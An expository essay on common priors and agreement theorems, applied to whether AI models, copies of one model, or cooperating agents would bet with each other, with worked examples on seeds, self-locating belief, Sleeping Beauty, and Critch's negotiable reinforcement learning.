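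| Weather | Agent 2's probability of rain | Contract pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4 | $0 |
| Rain | 0.5 | $22 |
| Dry | 0.4 | $20 |
| Dry | 0.5 | $2 |

Agent 1 values the contract at $11 in either weather. Agent 2 values it at $12 whichever probability the agent has. Both valuations are common knowledge, so the agents openly disagree about what the contract is worth, even though they don't openly disagree about the probability of any event. No common prior fits their beliefs. For two agents, Bonanno and Nehring propose that having a common prior means having no open disagreement about what any contract is worth. This gives a common prior a meaning without assuming an earlier stage, but it does not show that rational agents must have one.

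According to Hédoin, Aumann replied to Gul in 1998 that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, because axioms often concern situations that never occurred. Aumann proved that if agents with the same information always have the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. If their priors seem to differ at some real earlier time, they must already have received different information, and one can imagine a still earlier stage at which they agreed. Hédoin objects that this is circular, because the premise that agents with the same information have the same probabilities is the Harsanyi doctrine itself. Aumann does answer the charge that a common prior is meaningless without a real earlier stage, but he gives someone who rejects the doctrine no new reason to accept it.

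### Hanson's argument from the origin of priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, does offer a new reason. His argument relies on a single agent's beliefs being consistent with each other. For two agents, A and B, it runs as follows.

1. Every prior has a cause, such as genes or culture. A rational agent should be able to think about that cause. But in standard models everyone always knows everyone's prior, so no agent can consider how the priors might have turned out otherwise.
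2. Imagine A before it knew which priors the two agents would receive. Hanson calls A's probabilities at this point its pre-prior, *q*. They cover events in the world as well as who gets which prior. B has its own pre-prior, which may be different.
3. Suppose A then learns that it has received prior *p* and B has received prior *r*. Hanson requires A's updated probability for any event *E* to match its actual prior: *q*(*E* given that A has *p* and B has *r*) = *p*(*E*). He calls this condition pre-rationality.
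4. If the priors had gone the other way round, the same condition would give *q*(*E* given that A has *r* and B has *p*) = *r*(*E*).
5. If A thinks *E* is equally likely in both situations, then *p*(*E*) = *r*(*E*).

So A can keep a different prior from B only if it thinks the process that produced its own prior was influenced by the facts. Suppose A and B have priors of 0.6 and 0.4 that the delivery will be late, and A considers it equally likely that either agent would get the higher prior. The condition then requires A to think that it had a 60% chance of getting the higher prior if the delivery was going to be late, and only a 40% chance if it was going to be on time. By the same reasoning, B must think that B had a 60% chance of getting the higher prior if the delivery was going to be late, which leaves A with 40%. The agents therefore disagree about how they got their priors, as well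 as about whether the delivery will be late.

Hanson gives the example of a brother and sister who inherit different degrees of optimism. The rules of inheritance are the same for both siblings, and whether someone inherits a gene for optimism doesn't depend on how well things are about to go. Someone who accepts this has no basis for trusting their own inherited optimism over their sibling's pessimism. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson imagines you learning that someone has just put a probe into your brain and changed your prior at random, in which case you would probably want to reverse the change.

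The essay *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses Wei Dai's counterexample to pre-rationality. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. The robot breaks no law of probability by keeping the belief it was given. But to be pre-rational, it would have to treat the programmer's coin flip as evidence about all other coins, which seems absurd. The essay agrees with Hanson that the robot's position is wrong, but agrees with Wei Dai that Hanson does not explain how the robot should correct itself. Hanson responded that one can propose a requirement of rationality without having a method for satisfying it.

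Another problem, according to the essay, is that pre-priors are imaginary. No real agent has ever had one, so it is unclear why an agent should care whether its prior matches one. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for agents that already see an arbitrary cause as a reason to distrust a belief.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

People know little about where their priors came from, but the developer of an AI model can know a great deal about where the model's came from. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Suppose a developer trains A and B on the same data by the same method but with different seeds, and A puts the chance of lateness at 0.6 while B puts it at 0.4. Hanson does not discuss trained models, so what follows is an inference from his argument.

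The generator that picked the seeds had no connection with the ship. If the developer had swapped the seeds, the ship would have been just as likely to be late. So if both models know how they were trained, neither can think that its own seed was more informative. By Hanson's condition, they should assign the same probability to the ship being late, and so they have no speculative reason to bet.

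His argument does not determine what that probability should be, but he allows people's priors to depend on the average attitudes of their species. For AI models, a natural counterpart is the average over many training seeds. If A and B learn that ten models trained in the same way gave an average of 0.46, both could adopt 0.46. If they know only each other's numbers, 0.5 is a reasonable compromise.

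Some seeds may also produce better forecasters than others. If A has predicted past deliveries more accurately than B, A has a good reason to trust its own forecast over B's. But B can look at the same record, which gives it an equally good reason to trust A's forecast over its own.

### The group Dutch book

Another argument for common priors extends the Dutch book from one agent to a group. A bookmaker can pay B 45 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the delivery is late, and sell it to A for 55 cents.

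| | If late | If on time | Expected gain by own prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0.6 | +45 cents | −55 cents | 5 cents |
| B, at 0.4 | −55 cents | +45 cents | 5 cents |
| A and B together | −10 cents | −10 cents | |
| Bookmaker | +10 cents | +10 cents | |

The pair loses 10 cents whatever happens. If a sure loss shows that a single agent is irrational, perhaps it shows the same about a pair.

One objection is that neither agent has to care how the pair does as a whole. A expects to gain 5 cents from the contract. If it changed its probability to 0.5, it would refuse the contract and, by its current prior, give up that gain. It has a reason to change its probability only if it thinks B's is informative.

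A rational agent can also easily belong to a group that loses. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin will land heads, another is certain that it will land tails, and a bookmaker takes $100 from the two of them. If a third agent makes a sensible $5 bet on something else, the three together have lost at least $95, even though the third agent did nothing wrong.

If A and B instead trade for the same company, it is certain to lose $10 on 100 such contracts. The company should therefore make sure that both agents deal with outsiders at the same price. Any shared price, whether 45 cents or 60, prevents the bookmaker from buying from one agent and selling to the other at a profit. Sharing a price doesn't require a common prior, because an agent can trade at a price that differs from its own probability.

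Partners with separate funds can avoid the loss by betting with each other first. At a price of 50 cents, each expects to gain 10 cents per contract, compared with 5 from trading with the bookmaker. If both have $100 and logarithmic utility, they will agree on an even-money bet of $20, as before. After that, neither will pay more than 50 cents for a further contract or sell one for less, so the bookmaker can't profit from them. To an outsider who sees only these prices, they look like agents with a common prior of 0.5. The group Dutch book therefore gives cooperating agents a reason to trade as if they had a common prior, but agents whose priors differ may have to bet with each other first.

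### What counts as a trained model's prior

These arguments depend on what counts as information. The abstract of Aumann's 1987 paper allows a broad reading that includes "experience, upbringing, and genetic makeup". On that reading, everything that shaped a model could count as information, including its seed. Two different models would then never have the same information, so no bet between them could count against the doctrine. But the doctrine would also offer little guidance, because B could not use it to work out what A's seed implies about a ship.

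We can treat the probabilities a model gives at the start of a conversation, before it reads anything about the case, as its prior. Lederman similarly allows a prior to represent how someone is now disposed to revise their beliefs, rather than opinions they once held. We then don't need to find an earlier stage at which the model held its prior. A network with random weights has no opinions about ships, so even two models with the same training history didn't start with a shared opinion that training then updated.

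The agents' probabilities of a late delivery result from their training data, architecture, random seed, fine-tuning and instructions. Each of these counts as information if learning about it would give another agent a reason to change its own probability, and as part of the prior otherwise.

| What shaped the model | Example | Information or starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ten years of records for the route | Information |
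| Architecture and training method | How far the model generalises from a few late ships | Mostly a starting point, but partly information if the developer chose the method because it forecast well |
| Random seed | The initial weights | Starting point |
| Fine-tuning | Rewards for accurate forecasts, or for sounding cautious | Rewards for accuracy convey information about outcomes, while rewards for caution can shift the numbers without any evidence |
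| Instructions | "The dockers strike on Friday", or "assume the worst" | The strike notice is information, while the order to assume the worst changes how the agent acts or where it starts |

A model usually cannot list the training documents behind a particular probability, so it cannot share them, but it can still announce the probability. If B knows that A trained on records for this route and that B did not, B should move its own probability towards A's.

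### One developer or several

The rival positions lead to different predictions about rational agents that know each other's probabilities and training and have no reason to trade except speculation.

| Position | Same developer and data, different seeds | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi and Aumann, with seeds not counted as information | No bets | No bets once the agents have learned what each other's data imply |
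| Morris and Gul | Bets are possible | Bets are possible, even after the agents have shared all their information |
| Hanson | No bets | Bets only if each agent thinks its own training was more responsive to the facts |
| Group Dutch book | No conflicting prices for outsiders if the agents share an owner | No restriction unless the agents cooperate |

Even if Morris and Gul are right, agents from one developer may rarely bet, because small differences in priors leave little to gain. Suppose agents from two seeds assign an event probabilities of 0.52 and 0.50. By Hellman's bound, they cannot both expect to gain more than two cents from a one-dollar bet, so charging each a two-cent fee would stop them. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, both could still expect to profit after paying the fee.

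An experimenter could test whether agents reason as Hanson recommends by changing what they know about their origins. The experimenter would repeatedly offer a bet to two models from one developer without telling them why their probabilities differ, and then tell them that only their seeds differ. Agents that follow Hanson should then stop betting, while agents that treat their priors as beyond question should continue. The test would not show which way of reasoning is correct.

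For models from different developers, the dispute about origins is partly factual. Each agent may think its own developer chose better data or a better method, and both can check this against past forecasts. If A's forecasts have been clearly more accurate on similar deliveries, B should give A's probability more weight, and they should have less reason to bet. On a new kind of question there may be no such record, so we expect bets between agents from different developers to last longest there.

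## Whether copies of one model would bet with each other

Copies of one model have few reasons to start from different probabilities, unlike models from different developers. Copies are instances with the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds, but they may have received different inputs.

People use "the same AI" in several ways. The essay *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* separates, among others, having exactly the same weights, coming from the same initial training run, seeing the same text, sharing a memory and sharing a reward. Four cases matter for betting:

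- copies with the same input
- copies with different inputs
- copies with different goals or owners
- variants of one model that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further) in different ways, so that their weights are no longer identical.

### The same weights and the same input

Suppose a broker sends two copies of a model the same message about the ship. Each must name a side, "late" or "on time", and if they name opposite sides, they bet $1 at even money. If the model is deterministic, the same weights and input always produce the same output, so both copies name the same side and don't bet, even if the model reasons badly.

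Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* notes that hardware can also make repeated runs differ slightly. If two copies each independently name "late" with probability *s*, they name opposite sides with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is 50% when *s* is 0.5 and 18% when *s* is 0.9.

Neither copy gains on average, because each is equally likely to be on either side of a completed bet, and one side's expected gain is the other's expected loss. If each copy pays a one-cent fee per completed bet and *s* is 0.5, each loses an average of half a cent per offer.

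If the model puts the probability of lateness, *q*, at 0.6, the copy that named "on time" has also taken the worse side by the model's own estimate. A model can avoid this mistake by always naming the side it favours, but its copy will then name the same side, so the two will not bet.

The broker could instead assign the sides, so that one copy wins if the ship is late and the other wins if it is on time. The copies then receive different messages, but being assigned a side is not evidence about the ship. One copy should accept only if *q* is at least one half, and the other only if *q* is at most one half. Both should therefore accept only if *q* is exactly one half, in which case the bet has an expected value of zero for each copy.

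### Different inputs, owners or fine-tuning

Copies that read different documents have ordinary private information. Suppose the ship is initially equally likely to be late or on time, and the copies read two equally reliable reports, one indicating "late" and the other "on time". Once each copy infers from the other's offer what the other report indicates, both return to even odds and no longer have a reason to bet, as the no-trade theorem implies.

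Copies may be better at this inference than other agents. To work out what an offer reveals, an agent has to know how the agent making it would have responded to different evidence. A copy can consider what it would have done if it had read the other report. If copies share a searchable memory, each can also look up what the other has read, which leaves less private information to bet on.

However, an input can also contain instructions. If only one copy is instructed to assume the worst, the two could keep betting after they have shared every document. We therefore need to know the copies' instructions as well as their evidence to predict whether they will bet.

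Copies with different goals can gain from trade. *Two agents can have the same source code* (Skalse, 2018) points out that identical programs can pursue different goals. In a comment on the post, Robert Miles explains that a program that maximises the resources "I" control will seek resources for whichever agent is running it. Training can also give a single model different goals in different roles. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a model that plays the red, blue and green players in a game, with a separate reward for each colour. When it plays red, it has no direct incentive to help green win.

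Copies of one model can also have reason to bet or trade when they act for different owners. The two companies that insured each other against a late or punctual delivery could both use copies of one model, and the copies would sign the contract even though they agreed about the odds. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, Claude agents likewise made deals for people who wanted different things. But if two copies work for the same company and share one account, a payment between them leaves the company no richer or poorer, apart from any fee.

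Fine-tuned variants of one model can assign different probabilities to the same event even when they read the same documents. Suppose a developer trains one variant on an insurer's records of late deliveries and another to write cautious safety reports. The cautious variant has a reason to move towards the first's estimate, because that estimate draws on the delivery records, but its caution gives the first variant no new evidence. If the cautious variant also uses its higher probabilities of lateness when it bets, the two may bet even after the first has shared what it learned from the records.

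### Whether differing answers are disagreements

Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that Aumann's theorem does not apply to language models, because they have no beliefs. A model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens and samples from them. It may write that there is a 70% chance of rain because that sentence is a likely continuation of the text, without having assigned any probability to rain. If it changes its answer during a debate, it is responding to a longer input, which Konigsberg does not count as revising a belief.

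Konigsberg distinguishes genuine disagreement from "pseudo-disagreement". Agents genuinely disagree if they share a prior but have different posteriors because they have observed different things. They pseudo-disagree if their output distributions differ, or if they merely produce different samples from the same distribution. He says an observer can learn something about the models from a pseudo-disagreement, but nothing about the world.

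Copies of one model with the same input generally have no good reason to bet with each other. Suppose a model, when asked for the probability of a late delivery, answers 0.55 half the time and 0.65 half the time. Two copies will give different answers half the time. If each then acts on its own answer, one will pay the other 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the delivery is late, and each will expect to gain 5 cents. But neither has evidence that the other lacks, and they might swap sides if they ran again. Once they see both numbers, they have no reason to favour their own, so both should adopt 0.60 and stop trading.

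The spread of a model's answers can still give information about the world. Konigsberg accepts that extra samples can help find a correct answer and that widely varying answers can indicate a hard question. If a model has been right more often when its samples agreed, as in the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, an observer should be more confident of lateness when 19 of 20 samples predict it than when 11 do.

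His argument about private information also assumes that the copies receive the same prompt. If one copy has read a notice of a dock strike and the other has not, their answers may differ because their evidence differs. The second copy can learn about the ship from the first copy's answer, whether or not we call that answer a belief, as long as the answers respond to evidence reliably enough. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the stronger models' answers often do.

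Konigsberg extends his claim to models with different training. He allows that differences between their answers carry information, but only about the models. Elsewhere he compares a model's internal representations to a thermometer, which tracks the temperature without believing that it is cold. This comparison undercuts his view that the information is only about the models, because people learn the temperature from thermometers.

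Suppose late and punctual deliveries are equally common, and two models with independent errors have been right about past deliveries roughly 80% and 60% of the time. The first predicts a late delivery and the second a punctual one. The odds of lateness are 0.8 × 0.4 to 0.2 × 0.6, or 8 to 3, which gives a probability of about 73%. With only the first model's prediction, it would have been 80%, so the second model's disagreement is evidence about the ship. The calculation changes if the models tend to make the same mistakes, and Konigsberg is right to warn that agreement between similar models confirms less than agreement between independent experts.

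### Bets about which copy one is

Two copies could each know everything about a ship and the computers they run on without knowing which copy they are. Philosophers call beliefs such as "I am copy 1" self-locating. In Aumann's model, a state describes the world but does not specify who an agent is within it, so his theorem does not directly cover these beliefs.

Evidence about which copy an agent is can work much like evidence about a ship. Suppose copy 2 will pay copy 1 a dollar if both agree. Each copy sees a label that gives its number correctly 90% of the time, and the labels' errors are independent. If both labels read "1", each copy is 90% confident that it would receive the dollar, so at first both want the bet. But a copy that saw "2" would have refused, so each can infer from the other's acceptance that both labels read "1" and one must be wrong. Either label is equally likely to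 be the wrong one, so each copy should return to 50% confidence that it is copy 1.

If both copies know their numbers for certain and each cares only about its own money, copy 1 will want the payment and copy 2 will refuse, even though they do not disagree about any fact.

Caie (2016), in *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief*, found a more surprising possibility. Two agents with the same prior can openly disagree about an ordinary fact once their prior also covers who they are. Here is his example, applied to two copies and a ship. Both copies exist whether or not the ship is late, and both have this prior:

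| | "I am copy 1" | "I am copy 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| On time | 3/8 | 1/8 |

When the copies learn their numbers, copy 1's probability of lateness becomes 1/4 (1/8 divided by 1/2) and copy 2's becomes 3/4. Each knows everything the other knows, and this is common knowledge, but both would accept a one-dollar bet at even money, and each would expect to win 50 cents.

The prior is strange because it treats being copy 2 as evidence that the ship is late, although copy 2 exists either way. Caie calls a prior center-indifferent if, within each possible world, it gives an agent the same probability of being each candidate. He proves that agents with the same center-indifferent prior must agree about ordinary facts if two conditions hold. First, it must be common knowledge what each agent knows, and that each recognises this knowledge as its own. Second, the agents who share their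 knowledge must include everyone that any of them might have been.

The second condition can fail when the number of copies is uncertain. This resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Halfers" think that on waking, this person should put the chance of heads at one half, and "thirders" say one third. In *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief*, Caie adds a version in which tails leads to the creation of a perfect duplicate. Similarly, an AI developer could run only copy 1 of a model if a coin lands heads, and copies 1 and 2 with the same prompt if it lands tails.

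| | Heads, before the copy learns its number | Heads, after it learns it is copy 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose that a different model, B, always meets copy 1, and both know this. B knew that the meeting would take place however the coin landed, so it assigns heads a probability of one half. A thirder copy agrees with B, but a halfer copy assigns heads a probability of two thirds. The halfer copy would pay B 58 cents for a contract that pays $1 on heads, and both would expect to gain at least 8 cents. The copy would lose 8 cents per contract on average, because exactly one meeting follows each toss and half the tosses land heads.

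*Agreement on anthropics* traces this kind of disagreement to the Self-Sampling Assumption, the rule that you should reason as if someone had picked you at random from a reference class of observers. Agents with different reference classes can then disagree even if they know the same things. In the example, copy 1 considers itself a random copy of its own model, a class that does not include B. The philosopher John Pittard argued in 2015 that halfers should accept the possibility of rational disagreement between people who have shared all their information.

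Thirders have a similar problem before copy 1 learns its number, when a thirder copy gives heads a probability of one third and B gives it one half. Caie concludes that both standard answers conflict with the plausible principle that there should be some rational way of updating that guarantees agreement about the world once agents have pooled their information. He counts agents as having pooled their information even if a copy does not know that it is the one whose knowledge B has. One could object that such a copy still has something to learn.

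This difference need not affect betting. If B can make an offer only to copy 1, a copy that receives the offer learns that it is copy 1. A thirder copy then raises its probability of heads to one half and agrees with B. When B instead makes the same offer to every copy, it sells one contract if the result is heads and two if it is tails. At a price of *p* dollars, B loses 1 − *p* on heads and gains 2*p* on tails, so it breaks even at one third. That is also the thirder copy's price, although the two still assign different probabilities to heads.

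The Sleeping Beauty dispute is still open. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfers. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against them by supposing that Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she assigns heads a probability of one half, but after waking and updating on having been woken today, she should assign it a lower probability.

### Choosing a policy before copying

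A model could avoid bad bets between its copies by deciding how to act before it is copied. If it values a dollar equally whichever copy receives it, a bet between copies can never add value, because one copy's gain is the other's loss. Fees and risk aversion make the bet worse. For example, if each copy has $100 and values money by its square root, an even-money bet of $32 lowers a copy's expected utility from 10 to about 9.87. The model should therefore decide in advance to refuse all such bets, including bets about which copy is which.

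This argument depends on how the model values its future copies. If it weights each copy's money by the probability of being that copy in each outcome, a model with the strange prior in Caie's example should take the bet. Copy 2 wins in the late outcome, and copy 1 wins in the punctual outcome. In both, the winner has a weight of 3/8 and the loser has a weight of 1/8, so the weighted gain is 25 cents per outcome, or 50 cents in total. With a center-indifferent prior, the copies would have equal weights within each outcome and the gain would be zero.

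A policy of refusing bets may also require copies to share money. Suppose copy 1 will receive $100 and copy 2 will receive $36. Before copying, a model that does not know which copy it will be would prefer that each end up with $68, for the same reason that the two companies insured each other. After copying, a self-interested copy 1 would rather keep its $100. So the policy works only if the copies keep following it once they know which copy they are. A developer could try to train this commitment into the weights, which every copy would inherit.

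A language model may never get to choose a policy before it is copied, because it often learns that it has copies only from its prompt. Each copy could still ask which policy it would have chosen without knowing which copy it was. Whether it then has a reason to follow that policy, even when that leaves it worse off, depends on its goals and does not follow from the agreement theorems.

### Equal computing power

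By contrast, Li and Deng (2025) argue in *Will AI Trade?* that even with a common prior and no private information, agents with exactly the same computing power may trade, while agents with slightly different power will not.

Li and Deng suppose that each agent commits at the start to an endless sequence of moves. A deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there, so its sequence settles into a repeating pattern. They measure an agent's computing power by the length of this pattern, called its period. Each agent's payoff is averaged over the whole sequence. At first they require each agent to use its full period.

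Their main example is Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Suppose player 1 has a period of two and repeats HT, while player 2 has a period of three and repeats HTT. The full cycle takes six rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
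| Player 1 | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Player 2 | H | T | T | H | T | T |
| Winner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each player wins half the rounds. Because two and three have no common factor, every move in player 1's pattern meets every move in player 2's pattern exactly once per cycle. Player 1 therefore cannot time its moves to match particular moves of player 2. Its best option is to show tails every time, since player 2 shows tails in two thirds of the rounds. This would raise its average payoff from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 1/6. Player 2 cannot gain by changing.

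The possible gain shrinks as the periods get longer. If player 1 has a period of 1,000 and shows heads half the time, and player 2 has a period of 1,001 and shows heads 501 times per pattern, either can gain at most about 0.0005 per round. The players approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

If the periods are equal, the two patterns line up in the same way every time. One player must average a payoff of 1/2 or less, and that player could have gained at least 1/2 by choosing a pattern that wins every round. This is true however long the periods are, so the players never approach an equilibrium.

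Li and Deng's theorem covers two players whose periods grow without limit, while the difference between the periods becomes negligible relative to their size. The players can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some point on, their periods always differ. A more general version, for periods of any relative size, requires the greatest common divisor of the periods to become negligible compared with both. Having much more computing power therefore does not always help. For example, the greatest common divisor of *n* and 2*n* is *n*, so some games still have no equilibrium for players with these periods.

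They also let agents use less than their full power by choosing any period up to their maximum. In Matching Pennies, at least one player can then gain 1/3 or more by changing its strategy. Suppose player 1's pattern is at least as long as player 2's. If player 1's payoff is below 2/3, it can adopt player 2's period and match every move, for a payoff of 1. If its payoff is at least 2/3, player 2 is getting at most 1/3 and can reverse all its moves to get at least 2/3. If player 2's pattern is longer, the same argument works with the roles swapped.

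The mathematics does not show that identical agents would trade, because Li and Deng define "trade" as a failure to reach equilibrium. In the no-trade theorem, a trade is an exchange that every party prefers to refusing. The players in Matching Pennies cannot refuse. If they played for money, the loser would pay the winner in every round, whether Li and Deng classify the game as "trade" or "no trade". An equilibrium can also include voluntary trade, such as the insurance contract between the two companies.

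The result changes if the players are free to decline. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner $1, but either player can pass, and no money changes hands unless both play. If both always pass, neither can gain by playing, because it would have no opponent. Always passing is therefore an equilibrium whatever the agents' periods, and it involves no trade. So the theorem gives no reason to expect copies to bet voluntarily. It also does not support Li and Deng's suggestion that trading could stop if every agent used its full, slightly different computing power.

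The model also doesn't show agents adjusting to each other, since each fixes its whole sequence in advance. Li and Deng interpret the missing equilibrium as "persistent strategic adjustments". Their result also depends on the absence of true randomness. If both players tossed fair coins, they would be in equilibrium at once, even with identical computing power. Li and Deng acknowledge this dependence, but reply that AI agents typically use pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed seed determines. Even then, a player that doesn't know its opponent's seed may be unable to find the winning pattern. Two copies with different secret seeds could play for years without either being able to exploit the other, although they would never reach an equilibrium in Li and Deng's sense.

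## When agents that cooperate should still bet

Like copies that share an account, agents that share a single goal gain nothing by betting money with each other, as long as money does equal good in each agent's hands. Suppose A and B both want to deliver as much food aid as possible. A puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.2. A $10 bet between them would not change their combined aid budget. Their disagreement still matters because they must decide whether to pay for waterproof covers, and exchanging probabilities may help them decide better. They should also quote outsiders a single price, so that nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting with both of them (a group Dutch book).

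Cooperating agents often have different goals. Two companies may share a warehouse robot, or a family may share a domestic one. If the owners also have different beliefs, the best plan they can agree on may include a bet.

### A joint plan for parties that disagree

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers a machine that acts for two parties with different utilities and beliefs. The parties choose its whole plan in advance, including what it will do after each possible observation. They want a Pareto-optimal plan, which means that no other plan would make one party better off without making the other worse off, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

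Harsanyi proved that when the parties have the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal plan maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show why this fails when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each assigns a utility of 0 to no cake, 20 to half and 30 to a whole one. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

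A robot with fixed weights cannot follow the second plan. If Alice's utility has weight *r*, giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). The colour does not affect these scores. When *r* is one third or two thirds, two options tie for the highest score and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but then either Alice or Bob expects at most 20.

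The correct rule for two parties, A and B, follows in four steps.

1. The robot can choose at random between plans, so any average of two achievable pairs of expected utilities is also achievable. The achievable pairs therefore form a convex set. For any plan on its outer edge, there are weights *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub>, adding up to 1, such that the plan maximises *w*<sub>A</sub> times A's expected utility plus *w*<sub>B</sub> times B's. Each expected utility uses that party's own beliefs.
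2. A's expected utility is a sum over everything the robot might observe. Each observation *h* contributes A's probability of *h*, written *p*<sub>A</sub>(*h*), times A's expected utility given *h*. The same is true of B.
3. The plan can specify a separate response to each observation. After *h*, it should therefore maximise *w*<sub>A</sub> *p*<sub>A</sub>(*h*) times A's expected utility given *h*, plus *w*<sub>B</sub> *p*<sub>B</sub>(*h*) times B's.
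4. Only the ratio of the two multipliers matters, so we can rescale them to add up to 1. A's weight after *h* is then

*w*<sub>A</sub> *p*<sub>A</sub>(*h*) / (*w*<sub>A</sub> *p*<sub>A</sub>(*h*) + *w*<sub>B</sub> *p*<sub>B</sub>(*h*)).

A party's coalition weight, which is its preferences' share of influence over the joint plan, rises when that party predicts the robot's observations better than the other party does. The weights update by Bayes' rule, with the starting weights in place of prior probabilities. If both parties have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

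Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, describe the plan as the one a single agent would choose if a hidden coin had decided both whose model of the world was true and whose utility counted. Evidence for A's model is then also evidence that A's utility is the one that counts. They also built a simple agent of this kind and watched it settle bets in a small simulated environment.

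The formula also covers parties that share a goal. The hidden coin then affects only how the world works, so the weights are ordinary probabilities for two rival models. The two aid agents, with equal weights, would plan for a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. If it did rain, and each repeated its forecast for the following day, they would plan for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The better forecaster gains influence, even though the agents have no reason to exchange money.

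The theorem assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and no longer wish to revise them. Aumann showed that they can disagree in this way only if they have no common prior. If Bob has seen something that Alice has not, she should learn from him first. Critch suggests that she might even give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A plan that maximises Alice's utility and ignores Bob's can be Pareto-optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over the weights, and each will compare the offer with what it could get alone.

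### Rain forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2

Suppose A and B run a joint venture that will have $100 to divide tomorrow. They start with equal weights, and each has utility equal to the logarithm of its money. A puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.2. After rain, A's weight is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and B's is 0.2. If it stays dry, the weights are the other way round. With logarithmic utility, the plan divides the money in proportion to the weights, so A gets $80 after rain and $20 otherwise. By its own beliefs, each party values this plan as much as a certain $61, compared with $50 from an equal split.

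The parties could reach the same result by betting. Suppose each starts with $50 and they can trade contracts that pay $1 if it rains. The price is then 50 cents. By the Kelly formula for agents with logarithmic utility, each stakes 60% of its money, or $30, with A betting on rain and B betting against it.

| | At the start | After rain | After a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's coalition weight | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
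| A's money as a Kelly bettor | $50 | $80 | $20 |
| Price of a contract on rain the next day | 50 cents | 68 cents | 32 cents |

The match with Bayes' rule is exact for any number of bettors and any forecasts. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* shows that when an event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability it gave the event, divided by the price. The price is the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' probabilities. If we read each bettor's wealth share as the prior probability that it is right, the price is the overall probability of the event, and the update is Bayes' rule. The bettors take the price as given and do not infer anything from it, which suits parties that already know each other's beliefs.

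A market of such bettors can learn from outcomes even if no bettor changes its forecast. In one of the paper's simulations, 100 bettors started with equal wealth, and each kept a fixed forecast chosen at random between 0 and 1. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 periods, wealth was concentrated among bettors with forecasts near two thirds, and the distribution of wealth across forecasts matched the probability distribution a Bayesian would have reached from the same record.

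The stakes have to be the full Kelly amounts. If A and B each bet half as much, A has $65 after rain, and the price of a contract for the next day is 59 cents instead of 68. A commenter on the essay *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* suggests that smaller bets would work equally well, since they clear at the same price. The reply is that this is true only in the first round, because smaller bets move the wealth shares too little.

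Over many rounds, such a plan can leave one party with almost nothing. Suppose it really rains on 60% of days, and A and B keep forecasting 0.8 and 0.2. Both are wrong, but A is closer. Each wet day multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by four, and each dry day divides it by four. After 30 days, 18 of them wet, the ratio is 4,096 to 1. If the venture then has $100 to divide, B gets about two cents. QuantEcon's lecture notes *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* cover the general case and show that competitive markets can produce the same split as a jointly chosen plan. Prices then come to reflect the less wrong model, so a contract paying $1 if it rains would cost about 80 cents when it was worth 60. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, likewise find that in a Pareto-optimal allocation, beliefs and discount factors (how much each party cares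 about the future) alone determine who keeps a share in the long run.

### Bets that a party would refuse on its own

Abram Demski argues in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* that it is a mistake to conclude that the parties bet because each expects to win. Critch's proof starts from a plan that is optimal for the parties jointly, and it does not show that each party would choose each shift of weight for its own sake.

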